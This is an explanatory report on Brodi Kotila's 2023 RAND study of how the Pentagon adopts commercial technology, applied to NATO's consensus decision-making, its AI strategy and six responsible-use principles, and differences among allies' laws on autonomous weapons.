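# Brodi Kotila's defense technology research and the governance of AI in NATO

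## Who Brodi Kotila is and how NATO makes policy

Brodi Kotila is an American lawyer and political scientist who held senior posts in the US government before joining the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that has long done defense work. A 2023 study she wrote with eight co-authors examines how the US military adopts technology that private companies develop. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, faces a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Its harder problem is that its members have to agree on rules for using AI while each keeps its own armed forces and laws.

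### Kotila's career

The fullest account of Kotila's career is IDGA's *Dr. Brodi Kotila*, a speaker biography from a company that organizes defense conferences. It describes her as a senior political scientist at RAND, but it is undated, so this may no longer be true. Kotila has a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, a doctorate in the same subject from Harvard and a law degree from Yale. She also served as an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve.

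At the Pentagon, she worked mostly on personnel issues. From 2011 to 2014 she was special counsel to the Defense Department's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, and advised on sexual assault in the military, the role of women in the services and the repeal of "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", which had barred openly gay people from serving. At the White House Domestic Policy Council she led work across several agencies on veterans and military families, including mental health care and suicide prevention. She was then chief of staff to the Under Secretary of the Army, the service's second-ranking civilian, and worked on issues ranging from recruiting to the restructuring of headquarters.

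Kotila moved to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2015 and served as Assistant Secretary for Strategy, Plans, Analysis and Risk until 2017. She led the department's strategy and planning and managed an Office of Policy with 180 employees and a budget of roughly $40 million. At RAND, according to IDGA, she has supported both DHS and the Defense Department on strategic planning, legal and regulatory analysis, disaster response, and military personnel and health. That list doesn't include technology, so the 2023 study may reflect a later interest or just be one project among many.

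### The 2023 study and the limits of the record

*Strengthening the Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (Kotila, Drezner and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that the Pentagon's own research spending, though still essential, is no longer enough to keep a technological lead over rivals such as China. The Pentagon therefore needs technology from the private sector, often from firms and individuals that have never sold to the military. Over two decades it has set up offices to find such technology, including the Defense Innovation Unit, the Air Force's AFWERX and the Army Applications Laboratory. Kotila and colleagues call these offices defense innovation organizations and observe that they operate independently but often address similar needs.

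The researchers studied what slows a commercial product as it moves through this system. They first examined the parts of what they call the commercial technology pipeline: the offices, their legal authorities, and the processes for setting requirements, buying and funding. They then used game play to test alternative ways of running the pipeline. In this kind of policy game, participants act as the officials involved and work through a scenario under changed rules. A game can expose bottlenecks that are hard to see on an organization chart, but it can't show that a reform would work in a real department with real budgets.

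RAND summarizes the remedy as better information sharing and coordination between the innovation offices and the traditional purchasing system. Some people in Congress have probably read the study. *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, quotes "a 2023 RAND study" on the poor alignment of the offices' priorities, apparently this one, since the subject and year match. Kotila shares credit for the findings with Jeffrey Drezner, Elizabeth Bartels, Devon Hill, Quentin Hodgson, Shreya Huilgol, Shane Manuel, Michael Simpson and Jonathan Wong.

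Kotila has no known publication, testimony or public statement on NATO or military AI. The 2023 study is the nearest documented work, and neither subject appears in its abstract. The study is relevant to AI only through an inference that seems safe but is not one of Kotila's findings. Private companies build most advanced AI, so an army that wants it has to get it through something like the pipeline the study describes.

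Other people have written the literature on AI in the alliance, including Dominika Kunertova, who writes for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Reports by RAND colleagues do not fill the gap either. Hodgson, one of the eight co-authors, later wrote about AI directly. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) helps organizations match security safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life. Kotila did not co-write that guide, and having the same employer is only weak evidence that Kotila shares its views.

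### What RAND is and who pays for it

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its researchers helped develop game theory and nuclear strategy, and they have studied the military implications of AI since the 1950s, according to *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2025), a report from RAND's European arm. RAND works for the US government and has also produced classified and unclassified studies for Britain and other allies.

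Federally funded research and development centers do much of the American work. Each center is a private organization that a federal agency pays, under a long-term contract, for analysis the agency can't easily do itself or buy from an ordinary contractor. Federal purchasing rules give these centers unusual access to sensitive government data and suppliers' commercial secrets. In return, the centers may not compete with private firms for most other federal work. RAND operates four of them and assigns its roughly 1,000 researchers to projects across the organization.

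Three of the four serve the defense side. RAND's *Leadership* page lists the divisions responsible: Project AIR FORCE, the Army Research Division with its Arroyo Center, and the National Security Research Division, which works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and other parts of the Pentagon. Most of the funding comes from the offices that want the research.

The fourth center, which serves DHS, received about $86 million in support from the department's components in fiscal year 2023, a total calculated from figures in RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024). The Federal Emergency Management Agency provided $37 million, the department's Science and Technology Directorate $22 million, and the Secret Service about $500,000. The center's research topics include AI, drones, and facial recognition.

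RAND describes the resulting analysis as independent and objective, and points to its quality reviews and its practice of publishing methods and findings whenever possible. These are safeguards against a sponsor who wants a particular answer, but they do less to limit a sponsor's influence over which questions are studied. By RAND's own account, the DHS center takes on research by mutual consent with the department, and a lasting partnership with the sponsor is one of the main benefits of the model. The 2023 study takes faster adoption of commercial technology as its goal and looks for ways to achieve it. A defense ministry is less likely to commission a study of whether the military should adopt a given technology at all.

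### How NATO decides

NATO rests on a treaty that 12 countries signed in 1949. Sweden became the 32nd member in March 2024. In Article 5 of the treaty, members agree to regard an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Even under this central promise, each government chooses how to respond, taking the action it "deems necessary".

NATO's main decision-making body is the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat. The Council decides by consensus rather than by vote, so it adopts a decision only when no member objects. The committees below it follow the same rule. Much routine business goes through a "silence procedure," in which the chair circulates a draft with a deadline and the text stands unless a government objects in writing before then. A member can therefore let through a text it has no enthusiasm for, and even the smallest member can hold up a text that the other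 31 want.

Sweden's accession shows that national approval can take much longer than agreement within NATO. Sweden and Finland applied in May 2022. Türkiye at first withheld its consent to inviting them, but dropped its objection at the Madrid summit that June after the three countries signed a memorandum on Türkiye's security concerns. NATO then invited both countries, but each existing member still had to ratify their accession under its own constitution. The Turkish and Hungarian parliaments did not approve Sweden's until early 2024, more than a year and a half after the summit.

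The consensus rule is poorly suited to a fast-moving technology. Drafters look for wording that no government will object to, which is often general, and reopening a text means consulting every member government again. The defense of the rule is that governments more readily carry out what they have accepted than what a majority has imposed on them, which matters a great deal in an organization with almost no means of compelling its members.

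NATO also owns very little military equipment. The main exceptions are a fleet of radar surveillance aircraft based at Geilenkirchen in Germany and five large surveillance drones at Sigonella in Sicily. Nearly everything else, from infantry to satellites, belongs to the members, who lend forces to NATO commanders for a particular operation or period. The alliance's common budgets total well under one percent of its members' defense spending. "NATO's AI" may therefore mean either software that a NATO headquarters has bought for its own staff or the systems of 32 separate armed forces, whose purchases the headquarters does not control.

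### Strategies, standards and laws

Three kinds of rules bear on an AI system in allied hands, and they differ a good deal in force.

A NATO strategy is a political commitment. The members' 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, contains six principles of responsible use, on matters such as lawfulness and human accountability. A government that endorses the strategy takes on a diplomatic obligation to its allies, but no court will enforce it.

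A standardization agreement, or STANAG, is narrower and more technical. Members agree to use a common standard so that their forces can work together. One well-known STANAG sets the dimensions of a rifle cartridge so that one ally's ammunition fits another's rifles. Specialists from the member countries draft the standard, and each government then decides whether to ratify it, in full or with reservations. A government that ratifies the standard must then put it into effect through its own orders and purchases. This can take years, and NATO has no penalty for members that lag.

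National law is the only one of the three that directly binds a soldier, a procurement officer or a company. It includes each country's rules on buying weapons, handling personal data and using force, and the treaties that country has joined. These laws and commitments differ among the allies, sometimes sharply.

Suppose an ally wants to share a program that picks out vehicles in drone video. Under the strategy, the ally should make sure that people can trace how the program reaches its results, but the strategy sets no test for this. A STANAG on digital video can set the file format so that another country's computers can open the footage. It does not determine whether that country may run the program on the footage or fire at something based on the output. That country's own lawyers decide this, and they may reach a different answer from another country's lawyers about the same software.

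### What military AI covers

RAND describes AI as a dual-use set of general-purpose technologies, meaning the same methods have both civilian and military uses and suit many tasks. Most of those tasks have little to do with weapons. Armed forces use AI to predict when an engine part will fail, plan supply routes, translate documents and detect intrusions in computer networks. Errors in these tasks waste money or time, and a person can usually correct them, although a supply failure in wartime can also kill people.

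Image analysis is closer to combat. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software label objects in drone footage, because analysts could not watch all of it. Programs can now combine such images with intercepted signals and other reports to give a commander a single picture of the battlefield. Decision-support software goes slightly further by comparing courses of action or suggesting which threat to deal with first.

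NATO emphasizes this kind of help in its public statements. In a 2024 promotional video, the alliance presented AI as fundamental to "precise and timely decision-making", according to *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. NATO Allied Command Transformation's article *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a wider set of uses for AI, in operations, innovation, education and the development of new capabilities. That command, based in Norfolk, Virginia, prepares the alliance for future warfare. Both the video and the article are publicity, so they are better evidence of what NATO hopes to do with AI than of what its officers can do now.

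Targeting is at the far end of the range. Software may propose a target for a human to approve, rank a list of targets, or guide a drone through its last seconds of flight after jamming has cut the radio link to its pilot. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. Public debate concentrates on these weapons, but a human who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds may exercise little more judgment than one who has no part in the decision.

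In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation but does not create new kinds of vulnerability. This fits decision support particularly well, because commanders could always act on a bad report, but AI may deliver it faster, make it look more complete and send it to several headquarters at once. She also holds that victory in algorithmic warfare requires dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry data between sensors, computers and weapons. That may be too strong, since a drone's onboard software can keep working when the link fails. But cutting the link also stops the operator from intervening, so jamming gives armies a military reason to let the machine make more of the decision.

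These uses also overlap. A program that counts trucks to estimate an enemy's supplies can, with little or no change, provide the coordinates for a strike on those trucks. An ally that shares the program for estimating supplies may have no technical means of preventing its use for targeting.

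## How commercial technology reaches military use in the Pentagon and NATO

### What the 2023 study found

Kotila and colleagues published their 224-page study on April 30, 2023. It follows the commercial technology pipeline "from concept to fielding", meaning from the first idea for a military use until ordinary units have the product.

The main problem is that the parts of the pipeline fit together badly. The innovation offices have little reason to work with one another, "leading to inefficiencies and unnecessary costs", in words quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Kotila and colleagues therefore recommend information sharing and coordination, with incentives for both these offices and the traditional purchasing system. The incentives matter because an official who gains nothing from a coordination meeting can attend it and then carry on as before.

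The study is relevant to AI, though not specifically about it, because the US government's share of American research and development funding fell from 67 percent in 1964 to 21 percent in 2020, according to Perley (2025) in *How Can We Measure if Defense Innovation Works?* The Congressional Research Service lists AI among the fields where commercial markets now drive much of the most advanced work.

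Others were reaching similar conclusions. In the same month, April 2023, the Pentagon changed the mission of its Defense Innovation Unit, which now had to "scale" commercial technology as well as speed its adoption. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, defines scaling as bringing technology into full-rate production. The Atlantic Council complained in an interim report that month that the Pentagon could identify a key product and then wait years to write a requirement and ask for the money. This agreement is some evidence that the diagnosis is right, though people who study Pentagon purchasing tend to interview the same officials and read each other's work.

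### One product's route from concept to fielding

Suppose a small company sells software, mostly to insurers, that finds storm damage in aerial photographs. An Army brigade has more drone footage than its analysts can watch, and its officers wonder whether the software could be trained to find vehicles. The company and the brigade are invented, but the rules and dates are those of the American system when the study came out.

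**Finding the product.** The brigade takes its problem to the Defense Innovation Unit, which posts a short public notice. Companies answer with a brief pitch rather than a full bid. This procedure, called a "commercial solutions opening", usually leads to an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. By the end of this stage, the company has a contract for a prototype and the brigade has agreed to test it. The most likely problem is duplication. Another office may already be paying a rival firm to do the same work for the Air Force, and neither office has much reason to find out. The Pentagon's directory of innovation organizations now has 294 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a company with no military contacts has to guess which one to call.

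The Defense Innovation Unit promises prototypes within 12 to 24 months, by its own description in a 2024 report from CNAS (the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank). The brigade's trial runs from April 2023 to April 2024, at the fast end of that range. The company needs real drone footage to adapt its software, but some of the footage is classified and the company's engineers have no security clearances. The Army also has to approve the software before it can be connected to a military network. A large defense contractor already has cleared staff and secure rooms, while a startup may spend much of the trial waiting for them. In this case the software passes, and the brigade has performance data and a group of analysts who want to keep the software.

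Officials ordinarily write a requirement, a formal statement that the forces need a certain capability, before they look for a product that meets it. The innovation offices start with the product, so after the trial the Army has good evidence that the software works but no document stating that the Army needs it. In 2024, a requirement that concerned several services also had to pass through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, a Joint Staff review process. The Atlantic Council proposed a separate, faster way to confirm the need for commercial products that already work.

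**The purchase.** The software now needs a program office, the team that manages a contract, arranges further testing and supports the product in use. Contract law is less of an obstacle than people often assume, because the Pentagon may go straight to a production contract with the same company if the original agreement was competitive and the prototype succeeded. But a program manager has to want the software. The obvious candidate already runs a program for analyzing drone video, with its own contractor, schedule and budget. Adopting an outside company's product puts all three at risk, and the manager's superiors will notice a delay in the existing program much sooner than a missed opportunity.

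When the trial ended in April 2024, the president had already sent Congress the fiscal year 2025 budget. The next budget the Army could shape was for fiscal 2026, which began on October 1, 2025. Even if everyone had agreed, the company would have waited about 18 months for a budget line. But Congress had passed no defense budget by October 1, and much of the government shut down for six weeks. When Congress passes a stopgap law instead, it normally forbids new programs.

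People in the field call this gap between a successful prototype and a production contract the "valley of death". In the meantime, the brigade can pay for a year's license from its operating budget, and the Army can shift money from another program, though transfers above a certain amount need approval from congressional committees. These measures might keep the software running in one brigade, but they won't put it in the others. Stable funding also shows that budget officials and Congress support a product, and CNAS (2024) calls this "the ultimate form of stakeholder consensus".

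CNAS (2026) finds that the Defense Innovation Unit and more flexible contracts have helped narrow the valley of death, but that the strongest firms now struggle with the next step, moving from yearly purchases worth tens of millions of dollars to programs of record. These programs have institutional funding over several years and can be worth more than $100 million.

GAO's definition of scaling suits drones better than software. An extra copy of an image-recognition program costs almost nothing. The expense is in connecting it to each unit's computers, training the analysts, and retraining the program whenever the enemy repaints its trucks or the army moves from desert to forest. A budget that covers only the purchase will leave units with software that gets less accurate every year.

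### Would better coordination be enough?

Coordination would have helped the image company. If the program manager had heard about the trial when it began, the Army could have included some money for the software in its fiscal 2025 budget, which it was drafting in mid-2023. The money could then have arrived in October 2024, six months after the trial instead of 18. But information alone would probably not have persuaded the manager to reserve money for a product that had not yet passed its test, because Congress tends to cut budget lines that go unspent.

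*Ending Innovation Tourism* (2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is more pessimistic than the RAND study on roughly this point. It agrees that the innovation offices are disconnected from procurement, but blames the department's leaders, who failed to integrate the offices into the wider purchasing system, rather than the offices themselves. The offices are in the research chain of command, and "a research office cannot perform a procurement job". Many meetings with technology firms have therefore put little new technology into the major systems that make up most of the force.

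CSET proposes three steps: clearer and more public innovation goals, shared knowledge of what the market offers, and safe spaces for collaboration. Kotila and colleagues recommended similar steps two years later. But CSET presents its steps as short-term measures and holds that nobody can solve the adoption problem without overhauling the purchasing system, which it thought Congress was unlikely to approve soon. Whether RAND's remedy is strong enough depends on what the "incentives" are. A requirement to share reports would change little, but basing program managers' promotions partly on how much outside technology they bring in would be a good part of the overhaul CSET considers necessary.

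A later RAND report, *Integrating Innovation into U.S. Department of War Requirements Reform* (Mignano, Consaul and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on what coordination would involve in practice. ("Department of War" is the Pentagon's new secondary name.) The report describes a familiar problem of redundant organizations and unclear handoffs. It recommends that a common set of materials, such as user feedback, performance data and cost estimates, accompany a product from experiment to purchase. It also recommends clear criteria for when a product may advance, a dedicated mechanism to coordinate the offices involved, and predictable funding beyond the prototype. For the image company, this would mean that the program office received the brigade's test results in a form it could use, so the Army did not have to test everything again.

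Mignano and colleagues also warn that more coordination can hinder innovation offices. The offices need speed and autonomy to experiment, and every new link to the purchasing system gives someone another chance to slow them down. They propose a "separate-but-connected" model, in which the offices stay independent but hand over their results through fixed procedures. This seems sensible, although those procedures could grow into the kind of review the offices exist to avoid. The report is also weaker confirmation than it looks because it comes from the same institution as the 2023 study.

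None of these works can easily show how much poor coordination matters compared with other causes. Perley argues that the Pentagon still lacks clear ways to measure whether its innovation organizations work. When GAO examined the Defense Innovation Unit in February 2025, it made six recommendations, including measurable performance goals with numerical targets and deadlines. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether the system lost a good product or rightly dropped a mediocre one. Some products should not continue past a trial. The image software, for example, might do better than an analyst with no software but worse than what the Army is already buying.

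### What the Pentagon has changed since 2023

In December 2023, Congress made the Defense Innovation Unit legally responsible for coordinating the Pentagon's other organizations on commercial technology. The unit also received almost $1 billion for fiscal 2024, according to War on the Rocks. Its coordinating role addressed the duplication among innovation offices fairly directly, but gave the unit no control over the program offices that do most of the buying.

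In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process for setting military requirements. That November they began to put groups of related programs under "portfolio acquisition executives" with more freedom to move money between those programs. Such an executive could, in principle, move money from a disappointing video program to the image company's software without waiting for a new budget line.

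In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense complained in a memorandum about a "maze of competing front doors". According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum names six organizations as the core of the innovation system, puts the department's chief technology officer in charge of aligning them, and requires each service to write an innovation plan. The portfolio executives must also set aside money, called the "Innovation Insertion Increment", to add new technology quickly to existing systems. This comes closest to filling the gap in the example, but it starts with the fiscal 2028 budget, so no money can arrive before October 2027. One defense expert has objected that the memorandum has no clear goals or benchmarks and does little right away to reduce the number of front doors.

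In August, the Defense Innovation Unit set up a Bridge Program to deal with clearances, access to classified spaces, accreditation and testing, which slow startups during their trials. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll also issued a memo that summer giving priority to commercial solutions openings and other transactions when the Army buys software, as Bennet reported in *US Army to Prioritize CSOs, OTAs In Software Acquisition* (2026). Faster contracts are useful, but the image company already had one and got stuck later because it lacked a requirement, a willing manager and a budget line.

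The Space Force has gone furthest toward what CSET wanted. DefenseScoop's *Space Force creates office to accelerate innovative tech acquisition* (2026) describes a new office that will rank alongside the portfolio acquisition executives and focus entirely on the valley of death. That rank may let the office bargain with the buyers as an equal. But it adds another organization to a system that already had too many, and it is too new to have produced results.

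Staff turnover could undo some of this. Mignano and colleagues warn that innovation work needs to continue after the individuals who champion it leave. In July 2026, Owen West, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, announced new priorities, all involving AI. By mid-November he no longer held the post.

### Does the diagnosis fit NATO?

The following is an inference from NATO's own institutions, not a finding of Kotila's. How commercial technology reaches military use is a separate question for NATO's headquarters and for the 32 members, which do most of the buying.

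NATO's nearest equivalent to an American innovation office is the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which the members' leaders agreed to create in 2021. DIANA announces a military problem and holds a competition. In the first rounds, winning companies received €100,000, several months of training and access to test centers across the alliance, and a smaller group could then receive up to €300,000 more. The image company would be a plausible candidate. But DIANA does not equip armed forces, so the company would finish the program with some money, good contacts and test results, and still need a defense ministry with a requirement and a budget. The same gap exists in Washington, though it may be wider in NATO because DIANA and the ministries do not belong to the same government.

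The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund of about €1 billion that buys shares in startups. Twenty-four NATO members put money into it, but the United States, Canada and France did not. The Pentagon's closest counterpart is its Office of Strategic Capital, which mostly lends. In November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, that office announced a conditional loan of up to $450 million to Neros, a drone maker. Either kind of investment can keep a company in business while it waits for a customer, but a company that waits too long will still fail, and the public will lose its investment.

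The best evidence on NATO's own purchasing is *Effective Digital Capability Development*, a paper from RAND's European arm (Lucas, Huismans and colleagues, 2025). It lists barriers similar to the Pentagon's: bureaucratic processes, risk-averse procurement agencies, and poor collaboration between allies. It also reports a shortage of qualified staff and a need for more continuous contact with industry. The amount NATO spends on digital systems is hard to establish, because the spending is spread across many budgets and members define "digital" differently. Microsoft, which sells such systems to governments, sponsored the paper. That is a reason to be cautious about the paper's warnings of underinvestment, but less so about the barriers, which do not favor any particular supplier.

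Lucas and colleagues recommend spiral development, in which an organization starts using an early version and improves it in repeated rounds. This would suit image-recognition software, which needs regular retraining, but it fits NATO's committees less well because each round may need fresh approval from governments with different priorities. NATO can sometimes buy quickly, as it did in 2025 when it bought a version of the American Maven system within months. But that was a mature product from a large supplier that already had the Pentagon as a customer, so the purchase is weak evidence of a startup's chances.

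NATO members' defense ministries also struggle to turn ambition into results. BCG's *Defense Innovation Readiness Gap Series* (2024), based on surveys and interviews with officials in defense ministries, the European Union and NATO, found that the ministries' readiness to innovate fell in 2023 by an average of 8 points across 10 of the 11 areas it measures. BCG is a consulting firm that advises on such problems, and officials' opinions of their own ministries may reflect their mood as much as the ministries' performance. Still, the result suggests that slow adoption is not only an American problem.

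NATO therefore seems to have the same problem, but it is harder to fix there. A US Secretary of Defense can merge offices, abolish a review process and order program managers to set money aside, but NATO's secretary general has no such power over a member's defense ministry. NATO has to rely mostly on information sharing and coordination, which CSET regards as a stopgap in Washington. Members endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their June 2025 summit in The Hague to bring new technology into service within 24 months. That target is ambitious, given that the Defense Innovation Unit may need as long to deliver a prototype, and no one can penalize a member that misses it.

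Having 32 buyers gives a company more chances to make a first sale than it has in Washington. If the US Army turns the image software down, there may be no other American customer of the same kind, but a company that fails in Berlin can try Tallinn, where a smaller ministry may decide faster. Daily use by one army is also better evidence for the next buyer than any trial. The first order will probably be small, though, and the next ministry may ask for different features and require its own security approval before buying.

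## NATO's AI principles and the legal differences among allies

### The 2021 strategy and the 2024 revision

On October 21, 2021, NATO's defense ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy, which NATO (2021) announced as a plan for applying AI "in a protected and ethical way". The ministers had four aims: to set an example of responsible use, to speed up adoption and help allied systems work together, to protect allied AI, and to guard against hostile uses of it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the full strategy is not public, so outsiders have to rely on a summary.

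The July 2024 revision left the six principles of responsible use unchanged and the aims largely so, but expanded the list of intended results from six to nine. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and NATO's summary describes generative AI, which produces text, images and code, as both a tool to use as soon as possible and a source of disinformation. It also mentions newer concerns, such as a shortage of good public training data and the energy that large models consume.

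Two of the nine results could change what members do. Members are to take on measurable AI commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process, the regular cycle in which the alliance agrees on the forces each country should provide. NATO also wants an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using the test centers affiliated with DIANA, its innovation accelerator. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) found few details in the summary, which lacks deadlines and budgets.

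### What the six principles require

The list draws heavily on five similar principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. NATO's main addition was lawfulness. Suppose an army now chooses targets with the software that finds vehicles in drone footage.

Lawfulness means developing and using AI "in accordance with national and international law", as reprinted in *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Paganini, 2021). A commander who bombs every vehicle the software marks, without checking whether one is an ambulance, breaks this principle, but that would be illegal even if NATO had no AI strategy. The text also mentions human rights law "as applicable", which leaves each government to decide how much of it applies.

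The principle of responsibility and accountability requires a human to answer for what the system does. It fails if a strike kills civilians, the officer blames the software's recommendation, and the developer says the officer made the decision. An officer who approves a hundred recommendations an hour has probably broken it too, though the principle sets no maximum rate.

Under the principle of explainability and traceability, operators must understand the software well enough to question it, and investigators must be able to reconstruct a decision afterward. Developers therefore have to record the training data, the software version in use and the images it received. Failure to keep these records is the easiest breach to prove, because an inspector can ask to see them. Explaining a decision is harder, since nobody can say exactly why a large neural network identified a particular shape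 as a tank.

Under the reliability principle, developers must define what a system is for and test it for that purpose throughout its life. A commander who uses desert-tested software in a snowy forest breaks this principle even if the software works.

Governability means that people can notice unintended behavior and switch the system off. This is difficult to ensure for a drone that continues its attack after jamming cuts the radio link. Its designers could program it to abort the attack when the link fails, but armies want such drones because they can keep attacking despite jamming.

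The bias mitigation principle covers unintended bias in data and software. For example, software may mark farmers' pickup trucks as hostile if most of the pickups in its training footage belonged to insurgents. The principle requires developers to take steps against such bias, but not to succeed in removing it. A developer who never checks for it has therefore broken the principle, while one who checks and misses something arguably has not.

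### From principles to practice

In October 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one person. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) tasks it with turning the principles into practical toolkits and a certification standard. The standard was to be a "process standard", so a certificate would mean that an organization had built and checked its AI properly, not that the product had reached a certain accuracy.

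NATO's own project leaders must periodically assess themselves against the principles, and NATO bodies must comply with the standard once it exists. Member governments may use the board's work or ignore it. Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, has described the board as setting limits as well as giving guidance, according to Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. Under the founding text, those limits can bind only NATO's own staff and agencies.

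NATO began work on the certification standard in February 2023 and hoped to finish it that year. The July 2024 summary does not mention the standard. In it, NATO promises a growing range of standards and assessment templates, and says a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification is still to be developed. This suggests that the standard was either delayed or weakened, but doesn't show which.

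Much therefore depends on the members. In November 2024, Britain turned its own, similar principles into a directive for the whole defense ministry, Joint Service Publication 936. The Pentagon gave an office the job of overseeing responsible AI in 2022, but the office has too few staff to check much of what the American military is now buying. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts, according to a GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

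### Are the principles too general?

A duty to use "appropriate" judgment gives little help to someone deciding whether to approve a strike. Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), who both work on data science for the Dutch armed forces within the defense ministry, make this criticism in *Context is Everything*. They argue that existing frameworks treat the principles as universal and leave soldiers and engineers without clear guidance, so different people apply them inconsistently.

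They propose fitting the principles to particular uses. They sort operations by domain (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace), by type (offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, plus support work) and by level of conflict (peace, the "grey zone" short of war, or high-intensity war). Five domains, five types and three levels make 75 contexts. Transparency, for example, has different requirements under water and in orbit. An underwater drone may have to identify a mine within seconds from noisy sonar, so its operator needs a confidence level and a system that fails safely. A satellite operator often has hours or days to avoid a collision and can go through the calculation in detail.

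Meerveld and Lindelauf propose filling in the contexts through structured discussions among commanders, engineers, lawyers and ethicists, along with a database of past AI failures. This answers the complaint about vagueness well, but it is laborious. Six principles in 75 contexts make 450 combinations, of which the paper covers only a handful. Armies also tend to classify their worst failures, which would leave gaps in the database.

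The larger difficulty is that allies may set different requirements for the same context. Meerveld and Lindelauf write that in high-intensity combat, ethical and legal standards "demand full human control over weapon systems". Many Europeans would agree, but American policy does not require it. Meerveld and Lindelauf's method would at least show allies exactly where they disagree, which NATO's principles alone do not.

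### Where allied law differs

The table compares the three largest military powers in the alliance's west with Belgium, one of its most cautious members on autonomous weapons.

| | United States | United Kingdom | France | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | Signed, never ratified | Party | Party | Party |
| Basis for weapons reviews | Pentagon policy | Treaty | Treaty | Treaty |
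| European Convention on Human Rights | Not a party | Party | Party | Party |
| Treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions | Neither | Both | Both | Both |

Additional Protocol I, from 1977, contains the most detailed treaty rules on protecting civilians from attack. Its Article 36 requires a weapons review, a legal check of whether a state may lawfully use a new weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but that matters less here because the Pentagon has required such reviews since 1974. The bigger problem is that Article 36 does not require a state to show its review to anyone. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson would not discuss any particular system when asked about the Pentagon's separate policy review for autonomous weapons.

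Governments may also disagree about what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, not just the drone that carries the explosive. If one ally's lawyers accept this and another's treat the program as ordinary software, only the first ally will have reviewed it. Updates raise a similar question, since a retrained program may behave differently from the one the lawyers approved.

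Human rights law creates a sharper difference. Relatives of people killed by European forces can sometimes sue in the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against Britain in 2011 over civilian deaths in Iraq. In 2021 the court largely excluded deaths during active fighting between armies, but it narrowed that exclusion in a 2025 judgment on Russia's war in Ukraine. The United States has generally held that its human rights treaty obligations stop at its borders. European defense ministries therefore have more reason than their American counterpart to worry about having to explain in court how their software chose a target.

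### Human control and autonomous weapons

The allies use similar official language about human judgment and oversight. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several examples. American policy concerns human judgment over the use of force, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each government can decide what is appropriate, which is probably why they could all accept NATO's version.

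American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023). In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This claim goes further than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons that pass the reviews.

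Britain opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", but has argued that existing law is enough to govern them. France has said since 2021 that it will not field fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it accepts partially autonomous ones that stay within limits set by a commander. France gives up little with this ban, because few generals would want the machines it covers, which could rewrite their own mission or escape the chain of command. Belgium goes further and wants negotiations on international limits. It was also the first country to ban antipersonnel mines, in 1995, and cluster munitions, in 2006.

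American policy has moved the other way since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. For allies, the policy raises the question of whose law determines which uses are lawful.

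On June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. That is mostly right, but the memorandum also overlaps with several of NATO's principles, since it requires AI to be reliable and controllable and keeps commanders accountable. It has no equivalent of NATO's explainability principle, and it forbids only ideological bias. It mentions allies once, in a passage about sharing findings on foreign AI threats.

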